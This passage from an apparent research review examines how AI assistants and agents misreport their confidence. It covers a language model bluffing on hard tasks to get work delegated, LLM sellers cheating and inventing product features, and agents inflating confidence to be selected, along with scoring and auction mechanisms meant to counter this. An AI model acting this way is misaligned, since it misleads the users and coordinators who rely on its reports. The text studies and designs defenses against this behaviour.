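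The loss of discrimination between right and wrong answers is probably more serious for users, since they can't correct for it as they could for a constant overstatement. In the game, the gap between the model's confidence when it was right and when it was wrong halved. The model also stopped using most of the confidence scale, with 56 percent of its reports at exactly 1.0 and almost all the others at round tenths.

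### What the user loses

To measure how much this behavior harms users, Arghal and colleagues compared four cases: a user with no assistant, a user with an honest one, a naive user who believes a strategic assistant, and a sophisticated user who knows how often strategic assistants bluff. The gains from delegation are the benefit of having an honest assistant rather than none.

In a one-round example, a finished task is again worth 10, the user's effort counts as a loss of 5, and the fee is 1. Compared with doing the task herself, she gains 2.5 on average by delegating an easy task and loses 4.5 on average by delegating a hard one. Strategic assistants report high on every easy task and on 56 percent of hard ones. The table gives the user's total gain over 100 tasks.

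| Assistants and tasks | All reports honest | Naive user | Sophisticated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of assistants honest, half of tasks easy | 125 | 62 | 62 |
| No assistant honest, half of tasks easy | 125 | −1 | 0 |
| No assistant honest, a fifth of tasks easy | 50 | −152 | 0 |

In the first row, knowing about the bluffs doesn't help the sophisticated user. High reports are still reliable enough to act on, so she delegates exactly as the naive user does and runs into the same failures. In the last row, she saves 152 by refusing to delegate, but she misses the 50 that an honest assistant would have earned her, because she can't tell which tasks are easy.

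Arghal and colleagues divide the loss into "information destruction", which no user can recover, and "exploitation", which a sophisticated user avoids. Over two rounds and all 100 situations, the naive user loses 68 percent of the gains from delegation. Information destruction makes up 71 percent of that loss, so about 48 percent of the gains disappear for every user, and another 20 percent or so disappear only for those who believe what they hear. Where users think honesty is 90 percent likely, information destruction accounts for 95 percent of the loss.

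Teaching users to be skeptical would therefore recover less than a third of the loss, and it could even leave them worse off. If every assistant is strategic but more than 73 percent of them are able, a user who knows about the bluffing but underestimates how many assistants are able turns down too much good work and does worse than a naive user.

A larger share of able assistants reduces the harm to the naive user but does not eliminate it. If all assistants are strategic, she is worse off than with no assistant when fewer than 64 percent of them are able. Even when all of them are able, she loses 36 percent of the gains.

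These figures rest on some generous assumptions. Arghal and colleagues measured the model's reports only in the first round and assumed that it would always bluff in the second, where two thirds of the naive user's loss occurs. They also applied the able model's bluffing rate to less able assistants, although the smaller test suggests that those bluff less. On the other hand, 68 percent is the lowest figure for any version of the prompt, and the highest is 85 percent. The users are also formulas, and real people would probably fall between the naive and the sophisticated one.

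### Reputation among AI buyers and sellers

The Confidence Game assumes that the user draws the right conclusion from every failure. Reputation restrains sellers even less reliably in simulated markets where language models play the customers as well as the sellers, partly because these customers do not use sellers' reputations.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), copies of GPT-5.1 played four experts and four customers for 16 rounds. An expert diagnoses a customer's problem, picks a cheap or an expensive treatment, and sets the bill. The cheap treatment fixes only small problems, and an expert can give it but charge for the expensive one. In half of the markets, customers could recognize the experts they had used before.

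Experts told to maximize their own payoff nearly always planned to cheat, whether or not customers could recognize them. Customers earned a total of 55 when they could recognize these experts and 160 when they could not, compared with the 102 they would have earned if they had all stayed out of the market. When experts had no stated goal, customers earned more with recognition (184) than without it (103), though recognition made those experts only slightly more honest. Erlei and Meub conclude that customers looked at how low the prices were, did not consider the incentives those prices gave experts, and kept going back to experts who had cheated them.

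Reputation deters cheating less when everyone knows which round is the last, even if customers are careful. If everyone expects cheating in round 16, an expert gains nothing by behaving well in round 15, and the same reasoning carries back to the first round. Human sellers show a milder version of this effect. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of eBay in which negative feedback rose by 44 percent before sellers left the site. In the paper's own simulation, GPT-4o sellers misstated the quality of their goods when buyers' ratings were the only check on them.

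Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tried to fix the rating system itself. Their AI merchants wrote product listings and, under competitive pressure, made up product features in 63 to 80 percent of them, even though they had been told to be honest. The platform cannot check the features and sees only complaints, some of which are mistaken. Yang and colleagues also assume that buyers check a well-rated seller's claims less closely, so the same lie draws fewer complaints as the seller's rating improves. This is similar to the problem of the robust reputation, where those who are trusted risk less by lying.

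The proposed solution ignores complaints up to the level that an honest seller would get by mistake. Complaints above that level lower the seller's rating, and the drop is larger for better ratings, up to 4.6 times as large at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Merchants made up far fewer features once doing so reduced their sales, but they needed a short note after each drop in their rating, telling them to reconsider what might have caused it. Stating the rating rule in their instructions did not lead to the same correction. A penalty that would deter a calculating seller may have little effect on a language model that doesn't connect the penalty with its own behavior.

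### Changing the rules of the game

The honesty theorem covers one assistant, two rounds, a fee that does not depend on the result, and a user who can penalize the assistant only by no longer delegating to it. Most real arrangements differ in at least one of these ways.

The restriction to two rounds is probably the least serious limit. Arghal and colleagues use the second round to represent all future business, and the assistant's choice between a fee now and trust later looks much the same in a longer game. A longer relationship would give users more chances to learn, though, and a user who plans ahead might delegate a few unimportant tasks to test the assistant. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, study when a patient player can count on doing well by building a reputation for keeping its word. In their model, this requires others to be unsure which actions are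 available to that player, and the Confidence Game has no comparable uncertainty.

Users can also check an assistant's work instead of just accepting or refusing it. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, studies this case and argues that delegation that suits each user individually can still weaken the standards they share. Arghal and colleagues mention a pilot study of 180 people in which feedback on every item, together with a scoring rule for users, led people to check more and roughly halved their blind acceptance of wrong recommendations. Participants learned whether the assistant was right even when they had not relied on it, so a low report would no longer have hidden a failure.

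The model has no rival assistant, so the effect of adding one has to be inferred. Suppose the user knows of another assistant that charges the same fee of 1 and succeeds 75 percent of the time. Using it leaves her with 6.5 on average, compared with 5 if she does the task herself, so the first assistant now needs at least a 75 percent chance of success to be worth hiring. If its expected ability is average, she must be 83 percent confident that it is honest before she will delegate, up from 44 percent without the rival. The confidence needed for its reputation to survive a failure rises from 88 to 97 percent, so fewer assistants can bluff without risking their reputation.

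Even so, honest reporting would not become an equilibrium. A user who expects the truth would still attribute a failure to bad luck, however good her alternatives are. The benefit also depends on her knowing the rival's success rate, which she doesn't if the rival is another strategic assistant describing itself.

Earlier theory on rival experts is mixed. *Learning from Experts* cites Ottaviani and Sørensen's result that experts who care about how they rank against each other report just as they would alone, provided their information is independent. But in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), where a judge must choose between a real expert and a quack, the real expert tells the truth in equilibrium. Neither model includes a fee for each task, so neither settles how an assistant paid each time it is relied on would behave.

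A refund for failed work would directly reduce what an assistant earns by bluffing, though this too is an inference. An assistant that bluffed on a hard task would keep its fee only 15 percent of the time. If attempting the task cost more than 15 percent of the fee, bluffing would lose money on average, even in the last round. Easy tasks would stay profitable as long as the cost was below 85 percent of the fee. If attempts cost almost nothing, a refund alone would not deter bluffing, because the assistant would still gain from a small chance of keeping the fee. The user could also claim refunds only for failures she noticed.

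## Agents competing to be selected for a task

Some AI systems give the same job to several agents, each of which proposes a document, a plan or an answer. A coordinating program then chooses which proposals to use. If it can't check them all first, it may ask each agent how confident it is and use the proposals from the most confident few. A single assistant that is rewarded when people rely on it has a reputation to protect, but an agent competing for selection may need only a slight exaggeration to be chosen over a rival.

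### Paying for accurate probabilities

An obvious remedy is to pay agents for accurate reports. A scoring rule sets the payment based on the probability an agent stated and the actual outcome. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster maximizes her expected payment by stating her true belief, and as strictly proper if any other statement would lower that expected payment.

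Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. Suppose an agent states a probability r that it will succeed, then receives r if it succeeds and 1 − r if it fails. An agent whose true chance of success is 0.6 expects to receive 0.6r + 0.4(1 − r), which equals 0.4 + 0.2r, so it does best by claiming to be certain of success.

The Brier score, the rule in Hathidara's training experiment, avoids this by squaring the error. It pays 1 − (r − y)², with y again 1 for success and 0 for failure, so an agent that believes its chance of success is q expects

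q[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − q)[1 − r²] = 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)².

The agent's report affects only the last term, which is zero when r equals q. The agent therefore does best by reporting truthfully, and it loses exactly d² if it exaggerates by d.

### When selection is also a prize

That proof assumes that the score is the agent's only payoff. Suppose the agent also gains a prize b if the coordinator selects it, and that the score carries a weight w. An agent just below the cutoff can get in by exaggerating by d, and this pays whenever

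b > wd².

With a prize of 0.04 and a weight of 1, an agent can gain by exaggerating by up to 0.2. An agent that needs only 0.05 more would lose 0.0025 to gain 0.04. Quadrupling the weight only halves the largest exaggeration that benefits an agent, so deterring an exaggeration of 0.05 would take a weight of 16. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* proves that no finite weight deters every agent, since some agent can always be close enough to the cutoff to gain from exaggerating.

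In the earlier model, where lying carried a penalty, users' reliance rose gradually with the capability a provider claimed, so most providers inflated their claims by the same amount and users could subtract it. Here, an agent is either selected or gets nothing. Agents far below the cutoff for selection have no reason to exaggerate, while those just below it exaggerate by as much as they need to reach it.

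A coordinator can allow for this if it accepts every agent above a fixed bar. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) show in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that it should raise the bar until the loss from pretending equals the prize. With the numbers above, a coordinator that wants agents with at least a 0.6 chance of success should set the bar at 0.8. Agents between 0.6 and 0.8 then report exactly 0.8, those above 0.8 tell the truth, and those below 0.6 would lose more than the prize by pretending. The coordinator accepts the right agents even though many of the reports are false. But it has to know the size of the prize, which can't exceed 0.16 in this case because no bar can be higher than 1. The method also doesn't carry over directly to a contest for the top few places, where the cutoff depends on what the other agents report.

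Waiting for the results and giving the prize to whichever agent scored best also fails to encourage honesty, as *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) explains. Suppose one forecaster thinks an event has a 0.8 chance of happening and another thinks 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only when the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a probability of 0.2. If she instead reports something above 0.9, she wins whenever it does happen, which raises her chance to 0.8. Real competitors also act strategically. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games said he had modeled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games.

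Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for choosing the winner can make honest reporting strictly the best strategy. A lottery can do so if better scores raise the chance of winning in the right way. With two forecasters, each one's chance of winning is one half plus half the difference between their Brier scores. If the event happens, a forecaster who said 0.9 beats one who said 0.8 with a probability of only 0.515, so the organizer gets honest forecasts but often gives the prize to the less accurate forecaster. Over many independent events, a version with a separate lottery for each event picks the best forecaster almost every time.

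### How language models responded

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* tested how much language models exaggerate to get selected. Six agents, running three models between them, each looked for documents relevant to a web query, and a coordinator used the two most confident agents. For each of 200 queries, the researchers fixed each agent's documents, evidence and initial confidence, then asked the same model for its final confidence under different payment rules. As a baseline, they also asked without mentioning payment, because a model often gives a different figure when asked a second time.

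| What the agent gains from | Average change from the baseline | Agents below the cutoff that passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 0% |
| Selection | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Selection and a Brier score | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The cutoff is based on the initial figures. Only two agents can be selected, so most of those that passed the cutoff would still not have been selected if their rivals had also exaggerated.

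The score reduced exaggeration by more than the theory predicts. In these tests both the prize and the score's weight were 1, so an agent gained from any exaggeration that won it a place. About half of the agents passed up that gain, much as the model in the Confidence Game bluffed less than an assistant maximizing its payoff would have. In a second test, the researchers gave the models a tool that listed the expected payoff of each possible report without marking the best one. This help with calculation made the agents less honest, and 75.3 percent now crossed the cutoff with the same prize and score.

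### Audited pivot scoring

The paper's remedy is the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism. It pays each agent

− prize − displacement charge + (1/ε if audited, otherwise 0) × (result credit + w × Brier score),

where ε is the probability of an audit.

The first term cancels what an agent gains just from being selected. If selection brings an agent 0.04 in exposure or credit, the coordinator deducts 0.04.

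The audit term lets the coordinator check only some of the agents' work. The coordinator sets the probability of an audit before seeing the reports, then divides each audited agent's payment by that probability. If it audits three agents in ten, an amount of 0.9 becomes 3 for those it audits and nothing for the others, which still averages 0.9. It has to audit rejected agents as well. If it scored only the selected agents, an agent with a true 0.5 chance of success would expect a score of 0.75 if selected and nothing if rejected. Exaggerating that chance by 0.1 would lower its expected score by only 0.01, so the agent would gain by exaggerating if that got it selected. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) makes the general point that a standard proper score doesn't produce truthful reports when the decision maker sees only the outcome of the option it chose.

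The displacement charge, which economists call a Clarke pivot charge, makes an agent pay for what the others lose by its presence. The coordinator uses the other agents' reports to calculate how much value they would have provided without this agent, then subtracts the value they provide with it. The result credit pays a selected agent for the value of its own success. Together, the charge and the credit make the agent's interest the same as the coordinator's.

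In one example, agents A, B and C have true chances of success of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.45, and compete for two equally important places. A success in either place is worth 1, the prize is 0.04 and the score's weight is 1. If all three report honestly, A and B win. C can displace B by reporting 0.61, an exaggeration of 0.16.

| Payment rule | C's expected payoff if honest | If it reports 0.61 | Gain from exaggerating |
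|---|---|---|---|
| Prize and Brier score | 0.7525 | 0.7669 | +0.0144 |
| Same, with the prize cancelled | 0.7525 | 0.7269 | −0.0256 |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.7525 | 0.5769 | −0.1756 |

In the last row, A and B would have provided 1.30 without C. With C in B's place, only A's 0.70 is left, so C is charged 0.60. C expects only 0.45 in result credit, so it loses 0.15, in addition to the 0.0256 that its exaggeration takes off its score. An honest B is also charged, because it keeps C out, but its charge is 0.45 and it expects 0.60 in credit.

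With the charge and the credit alone, the coordinator would still choose the right agents, but the probabilities they report could be wrong. C would earn the same from any report below 0.60, because none would change who wins. In one of the paper's examples, an agent with a belief of 0.165 could report anything from 0.01 to 0.36 without affecting its payoff. Adding the Brier score makes reporting its true belief an agent's single best choice.

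Payments are erratic when audits are rare. If the coordinator audits 30 percent of the time, an honest B gains 0.91 on average. It gains about 5.7 if it passes an audit, but in the 70 percent of cases with no audit, it receives nothing and owes the 0.45 charge. In the paper's web-search test, auditing one agent in ten made payments vary about 15 times as much as auditing everyone, and the coordinator audited nobody in more than half of the rounds. This variation might be a problem for a small company, though not for agents that care only about their average earnings.

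### The simpler compensated score

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) illustrates the scheme in the middle row of the table with a mayor who uses a rain forecast to choose between the town park and a private banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner. If the mayor knows what the forecaster gains from each venue, she can adjust the fee to offset those gains and add a payment based on a proper scoring rule. The forecaster then has no financial reason to distort the forecast.

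In theory, this compensated score is just as truthful as audited pivot scoring. When a program chose each agent's best-paying report, the reports were honest and the selection was correct every time under both schemes. The displacement charge only increases the penalty for mistakes. If C has to exaggerate by d to take a place, it loses d² under the compensated score but roughly d under audited pivot scoring, which is much more when d is small.

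The comparison is less clear when language models choose the reports. The next table comes from the test in which agents could look up the payoffs.

| | Compensated score | Audited pivot scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Right agents in the right order | 92.5% | 85.5% |
| Agents that wrongly crossed the cutoff | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Average distance between report and belief | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Best-paying report chosen | 93.7% | 86.7% |
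| Average squared error of reports | 0.412 | 0.403 |

The simpler scheme led to the right selection more often, and the seven-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, audited pivot scoring admitted fewer agents that should have been excluded. Both results can hold because swapping first and second place makes the order wrong without admitting any such agent.

The last row is only weak evidence for audited pivot scoring. The agents' initial beliefs had an average squared error of about 0.414, so perfectly honest reports would have had the same error. The slightly lower figure comes from reports that differed from the agents' beliefs and happened to be closer to the truth.

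Audited pivot scoring did better in simulations that added random errors to the agents' payoff calculations. With moderate errors, agents' reports changed the selection 18.6 percent of the time under the compensated score and 11.2 percent under audited pivot scoring. The compensated score matched this only when its weight was about eight times as large, which also makes its payments vary much more. So the displacement charge helps against random miscalculation, but the language models' own errors may not have been random. A coordinator that can measure the prize accurately has good reason to start with the simpler scheme.

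### Checking only the winner

Auditing rejected agents can be expensive or impossible, since it requires work that nobody will use. Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026) propose an auction that avoids such audits in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*. Each provider states its chance of success and its cost. The coordinator calculates a score for each provider by multiplying the chance by the task's value and subtracting the cost, and the highest score wins. The winner receives the task's value only if its work passes an evaluation, and the runner-up's score is deducted whether or not it passes.

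If the task is worth 1 and each of the three agents above would spend 0.10 on it, their expected values after costs are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.35, so A wins. It receives 0.50 if it succeeds and owes 0.50 if it fails. On average, it gains 0.10 after costs, which equals its lead over B. If C exaggerated enough to win, it would receive 0.40 for a success and owe 0.60 for a failure, losing 0.25 on average after costs.

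Losing agents neither pay nor receive anything, so the coordinator doesn't need to check their work. However, the coordinator learns less, because the auction gives agents no reason to report their chance of success accurately. An agent earns the same whether it reports a chance of 0.70 and a cost of 0.10 or a chance of 0.80 and a cost of 0.20. Agents also bid on their chance of satisfying the evaluator, which differs from their chance of doing the task properly if the evaluator is easy to impress.

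A language model may not bid truthfully even in an auction where truth is the best strategy. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested two models in one such auction. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly its true value of 90 in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only once. Llama 3.1 8B's bids ranged from 75 to 100, but on average they were less than one point too low, and the right bidder still won every time.

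### Correcting bids from past results

All of these payments encourage an agent to report what it believes, which helps only if its beliefs are accurate. In the web-search experiment, the agents' beliefs had an average squared error of 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 an agent would have scored by answering 0.5 every time. Better calibration also doesn't guarantee a better selection. When the agents revised their beliefs together, the error fell to 0.198, but selecting the two most confident agents then produced worse documents than before.

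*Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) corrects agents' reports instead of rewarding honesty. The system splits a question into steps and asks each agent for its confidence in each step, as a number between 0 and 1. A calibrator trained on public test questions converts that number into the success rate that has usually accompanied it on similar tasks. Agora then subtracts a penalty for cost and gives the step to the highest bidder, with no money changing hands.

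Calibration matters because an auction without it tends to pick the most overconfident agent. For example, an agent that reports a confidence of 0.95 but succeeds 60 percent of the time would beat one that reports 0.85 and succeeds 80 percent of the time. Calibration cut Grok 4.1's average gap between confidence and success from 0.222 to 0.023. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without calibration.

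| Test | Strong single model | Auction with raw confidence | Auction with corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA (questions about scientific papers) | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

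An auction that accepted the agents' bids without correction did worse than a single strong model used for every task on four of the five tests. With corrected bids, the auction did better than the single model on all five. The gain was very small on SciCode, where the calibrator used to correct the bids had been trained on competitive programming rather than scientific code. AIME has only 30 questions, so the gain there amounts to about one extra correct answer.

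An optional second correction updates as results come in, but it needs reliable labels showing which answers were right. The MMLU-Pro figure used the true answers as these labels. Without them, the score was 70.7, still above the single model's.

Agora's agents gained nothing from winning, so these results don't show how well the method would work if agents had an incentive to win. An agent that claimed 0.99 on every task would get its average success rate as its corrected confidence, which is accurate on average but useless for deciding which tasks to give it. An agent could also report honestly while the calibrator was learning and start to inflate afterwards. Only the second correction would catch this, and only after the agent had failed some tasks.

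*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) also avoids relying on models' opinions of themselves, but its agents gain or lose money on their bids. Each agent buys a partly finished task from the agent before it, does some work and sells it to the next. The last agent collects the reward if the task succeeds. A small network attached to each agent learns from actual profits how much to bid, without asking the language model about its chances. An agent that overvalues its own work loses money until its bids come down. The market needs competing bidders, because when only one agent could take the next step, it bid as little as possible and the agents before it couldn't cover their costs.

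### What each arrangement needs

| Arrangement | Must the coordinator know the prize? | Whose work must it check? | What payments must it enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensated score | Yes | A random sample, including rejected agents | Scores, minus the prize |
| Audited pivot scoring | Yes, but small errors do less harm | A random sample, including rejected agents | Scores and credits, minus the prize and the displacement charge |
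| Error-aware reverse auction | No, but it assumes there isn't one beyond the payment | The winner | A reward for success and a debt for failure |
| Agora | No, but it assumes agents don't respond to one | Past tasks with known answers | None |

The hardest requirement is probably knowing what selection is worth to an agent. Selection can bring the agent's provider publicity, data or later business that the coordinator can't see. Boutilier shows that a decision maker who is unsure of an expert's stake can limit how far the expert will misreport but can't generally ensure a truthful report.

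A small error in estimating the prize can have a large effect. If the coordinator in the three-agent example underestimates the prize of 0.04 by 5 percent, a benefit of 0.002 remains. An agent can then gain by exaggerating by up to 0.045 under the compensated score, more than a fifth of the limit without compensation. Under audited pivot scoring, the limit is about 0.002. In tests reported in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, a 5 percent error cut the share of correct selections from 100 percent to about 15 percent with the compensated score and 46.5 percent with audited pivot scoring.

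Payments also give agents with the same owner a reason to cooperate. Suppose one company runs both A and C. If C reports zero, it loses about 0.20 in score, but A's displacement charge falls from 0.45 to zero, so the company gains about 0.25 overall. The mechanism has no defense against this kind of collusion, which is left to later work.

A company that runs every agent itself can set the rewards and knows what selection is worth, but it may also be able to avoid the problem by removing the reward for selection. When the agents belong to different companies, as in an open directory, selection has real value that is largely hidden from the coordinator, and the coordinator needs a contract or a deposit before it can collect a charge from an agent that fails.

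## Rival providers competing for the same user

A person choosing between AI companies has no coordinator to run audits or collect deposits for her. Competition might keep providers honest instead, since a provider that exaggerates should lose customers to one that doesn't. Whether this happens depends on what the rivals know about each other and how users choose between them.

Suppose two providers' assistants have reviewed the same 100 contracts, and both providers have seen all the results. Each provider can then reveal any results the other leaves out. If each has privately tested only its own assistant, neither can do this, and the user hears two unsupported claims instead of one.

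### Rivals who know the same facts

If assistant A gets 80 contracts right in a shared test and assistant B gets 60, A's provider gains by publishing the scores, even though B's provider would rather keep quiet. If the scores were reversed, B's provider would publish them. In both cases the user learns the result without having to work out what a provider's silence means.

Gentzkow and Kamenica state the general condition for full disclosure in *Competition in Persuasion* (2016). Full disclosure is the only equilibrium if, whatever the truth is, at least one sender wants it known. With anything less, the user would sometimes have a false belief, and the sender who would gain from correcting it could do so.

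*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) asks whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant evidence. If the user is sophisticated and knows what evidence there could be, competition may be unnecessary, because even a single seller discloses to a skeptical buyer. If she is naive or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough, but it can make up for her lack of skepticism when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, many receivers guessed too high when the sender did not reveal the secret number. A second sender who had seen the same number and earned more from low guesses would have corrected them.

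AI providers disagree about whose assistant is better, but they all want users to delegate work to an assistant. If two competing assistants miss the same kind of contract clause equally often, neither provider gains by publishing that fact, so a naive user won't learn it from either.

### When one disclosure replaces another

Providers may also hold different evidence about the same fact. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, study senders who each may or may not have a piece of evidence, and who can show it or pretend to have none. If neither showing nor hiding evidence is costly, each sender discloses exactly what it would alone. One sender's disclosure discourages the other's when disclosure is costly, and encourages it when concealment is costly, perhaps because of a fine.

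Both effects arise because people expect further evidence to move others towards their own beliefs. Suppose a provider's tests justify a 60 percent belief that its assistant is reliable, while a user who hears nothing would put it at 50 percent. If raising the user's belief by ten points is worth exactly what publishing costs, the provider is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. Now add a rival whose evidence settles the question half the time. If the provider stays silent, it expects the user's belief to average 60 percent when the rival settles the question and to stay at 50 percent otherwise, which averages 55. Publishing would now gain only five points, too little to justify the cost, so the provider stays silent and relies on the rival's evidence.

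When hiding evidence carries a penalty, competition instead encourages providers to publish. Suppose a provider's tests justify only 40 percent confidence and the penalty is also worth ten points. Without a rival, the provider is indifferent between hiding and publishing. With a rival, hiding leaves the user's expected confidence at 45 percent, so the provider would gain five points but risk losing ten, and it publishes.

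When disclosure is costly, the user can be worse off with two senders than with one, whether the two want to push her beliefs in the same direction or in opposite directions. Lowering the cost for both of them can also hurt her. As an example of a penalty for concealment, Kartik and colleagues cite the $70 million that US regulators fined Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. In a market with several AI providers, requiring them to report test results looks like a safer policy than making testing cheaper, at least if users draw the right conclusions when a provider discloses nothing, as the model assumes.

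### Rivals who know only their own quality

If each provider knows only its own assistant and nobody can check its claims, competition does not by itself make providers more honest. Each provider makes whichever claim wins the user most often. *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016) found that people exaggerated more over time in a laboratory game with two competing senders.

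Unchecked claims can still be informative if the senders care somewhat about what the user gets. *Competitive cheap talk* (Li, Rantakari and Yang, 2016) studies two senders, each of which knows the return on its own project. Exactly one project will go ahead. Both senders share some of the decision maker's interests, but each is biased towards its own project.

A small example shows how this can work. Two assistants have qualities anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood. Each provider values the quality of whichever assistant the user picks, plus an extra b if she picks its own. Each calls its assistant "strong" or "ordinary". The user prefers a strong one and tosses a coin if the claims match. Saying "strong" raises a provider's chance of selection by one half, whatever the rival says. The provider therefore compares what it would get from being picked, q + b, with the rival's average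 quality of 1/2, and says "strong" if

q > 1/2 − b.

If b is 0.1, providers call assistants with quality above 0.4 "strong", and the user gets an average quality of 0.62. She would get 0.5 by choosing at random and 0.67 if she knew both assistants' qualities. Once b reaches 1/2, every provider says "strong" and she learns nothing.

Li and colleagues find that reducing one sender's bias makes both senders' reports more precise. In the equilibrium that is best for the decision maker, the less biased sender can veto the other's project. But commercial rivals have little reason to care how well the other company's product serves a customer, so the result probably applies better to two agents run by one company than to agents run by rival companies.

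*Multi-period competitive cheap talk with very biased experts* (Schmidbauer, 2016) drops the assumption of a shared interest. Each expert gains only if the decision maker adopts that expert's own project. Their claims can still inform her if she can reject every project and consider new ones in the next period, because an expert with a poor project then has a reason to admit it and wait for a better one. The more the experts value the future, the more informative they are. An AI assistant's provider might behave this way if it earned more from tasks that suited the assistant, but a flat fee for every task gives it no reason to wait for a more suitable one.

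Competition encourages honest disclosure more when claims can be checked. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020) models senders who each choose how much to reveal about their own proposal. Each sender reveals more as the number of senders grows, and disclosure becomes complete as that number approaches infinity.

The earlier example of a lenient test, which 60 percent of assistants passed although only 30 percent were competent, shows why. If two providers both use that test and the user chooses at random when both assistants pass, each provider gets the job 42 percent of the time. Suppose one provider switches to a stricter test that every competent assistant passes but only half of all assistants pass. An assistant that passes now has a 60 percent chance of being competent, compared with 50 percent for the rival's, so the user chooses this provider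 whenever its assistant passes, which is half the time. The rival then has a reason to adopt an even stricter test.

### A market of biased assistants

Assistants may also distort information that isn't about themselves. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) find that if the providers' biases roughly cancel out, a user can do as well with several assistants that each pursue someone else's goals as with one that fully shares her own.

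Their example is a doctor who consults AI assistants sponsored by drug companies. Each sponsor wants patients to get well but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. Suppose there are three drugs, and the right one for a patient is worth 0.6 to the doctor and a wrong one 0.4. Each sponsor assigns the same values but adds 0.3 for its own drug, so no sponsor's values match hers exactly. Averaging the three sponsors' values adds 0.1 to every drug, which leaves the right drug ranked first.

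The general condition is that some weighted average of the providers' values comes close to the user's. If U_i(a, y) is what provider i gains when the user takes action a and the facts are y, and u(a, y) is what she gains, there must be weights w_i, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

|Σ w_i U_i(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every set of facts. Mathematicians call the set of all such averages the convex hull, so the user's values must lie within ε of the convex hull of the providers' values, give or take a constant. Nobody has to know the weights. They only have to exist.

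In the doctor's case, ε is zero. If the maker of the third drug offered no assistant, the best available average would favor the other two drugs by 0.15, and ε would be 0.075. The condition also weakens if some patients need no drug, because all three sponsors gain only when the doctor prescribes one. The average then favors prescribing by 0.1, and ε is 0.05. AI providers share a similar bias, since each earns money only when users delegate.

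Collina and colleagues prove three main results, which differ in how the user behaves. Each holds in every equilibrium among the providers.

| What the user does | What else has to be true | How well she does |
|---|---|---|
| Consults every assistant and makes the best use of all of them | A single assistant that shared her goals could teach her the best action | Within 2ε of what she would get from that assistant |
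| Consults every assistant, says honestly what she believes, and usually but not always takes the better option | What she knows and what the assistants know overlap more than they complement each other | Within 2ε of the best possible result, less allowances for errors in her estimates and choices |
| Tests every assistant, then uses only the one that serves her best | Nothing | Within 2ε of what she would get from an assistant that shared her goals |

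The allowance for errors in the middle row can be very large. With three possible actions and a 5 percent chance of failing to reach agreement, the formula requires about 180 trillion rounds of conversation to keep the bound on errors in the user's estimates to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a worst case, and real conversations might settle much sooner, but the theorem guarantees little to a user who asks only a few questions.

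### Testing every assistant and keeping the best

The result in the last row is the most relevant to choosing an assistant. The providers first fix how their assistants will behave. The user then works out her average gain from each assistant across the kinds of task she has, and uses only the one with the highest average.

In the doctor example, suppose each drug is right for a third of patients, and the best assistant available is sponsored by drug A's maker and recommends drug A to everyone. With no better information, the doctor follows it, and her patients' treatment is worth 0.47 on average. Drug B's maker also gains 0.47, because it cares about patients but sells nothing. If it offered an impartial assistant, the doctor would switch. Treatment would then be worth 0.6, and B's maker would also collect its bonus on a third of patients, for a total of 0.7. B's maker therefore gains by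 offering the impartial assistant, and A's maker can't win the doctor back with a biased one.

The proof generalizes this. Suppose the user were doing more than 2ε worse than she would with an assistant that shared her goals. Any provider could offer such an assistant, and she would choose it. In equilibrium no provider wants to, so each must like the present outcome at least as much as the one she would get from that assistant. The present outcome therefore also scores at least as high on the weighted average of their values. That average is within ε of her own values for both outcomes, so she can't be doing more than 2ε worse.

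This argument relies on an unusual feature of the game, which is that a provider still cares what the user does after she rejects it. B's maker offers an impartial assistant because it wants fewer needless prescriptions of drug A, and it would be just as happy if another provider offered one. A software company that loses a customer may not care how well her contracts turn out. But it does want her fee, and when users choose by measured value, it can earn that fee by offering more measured value.

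Her choice depends on the assistant's reports about individual tasks, because they affect how well she does during the test, and not on the providers' claims about themselves. In the one-round example based on the work of Arghal and colleagues, an honest assistant was worth 125 to the user over 100 tasks, half of them easy. If she believed an assistant that claimed high confidence every time, she would lose 100. A user who measured these results would choose the honest assistant without having to judge its honesty.

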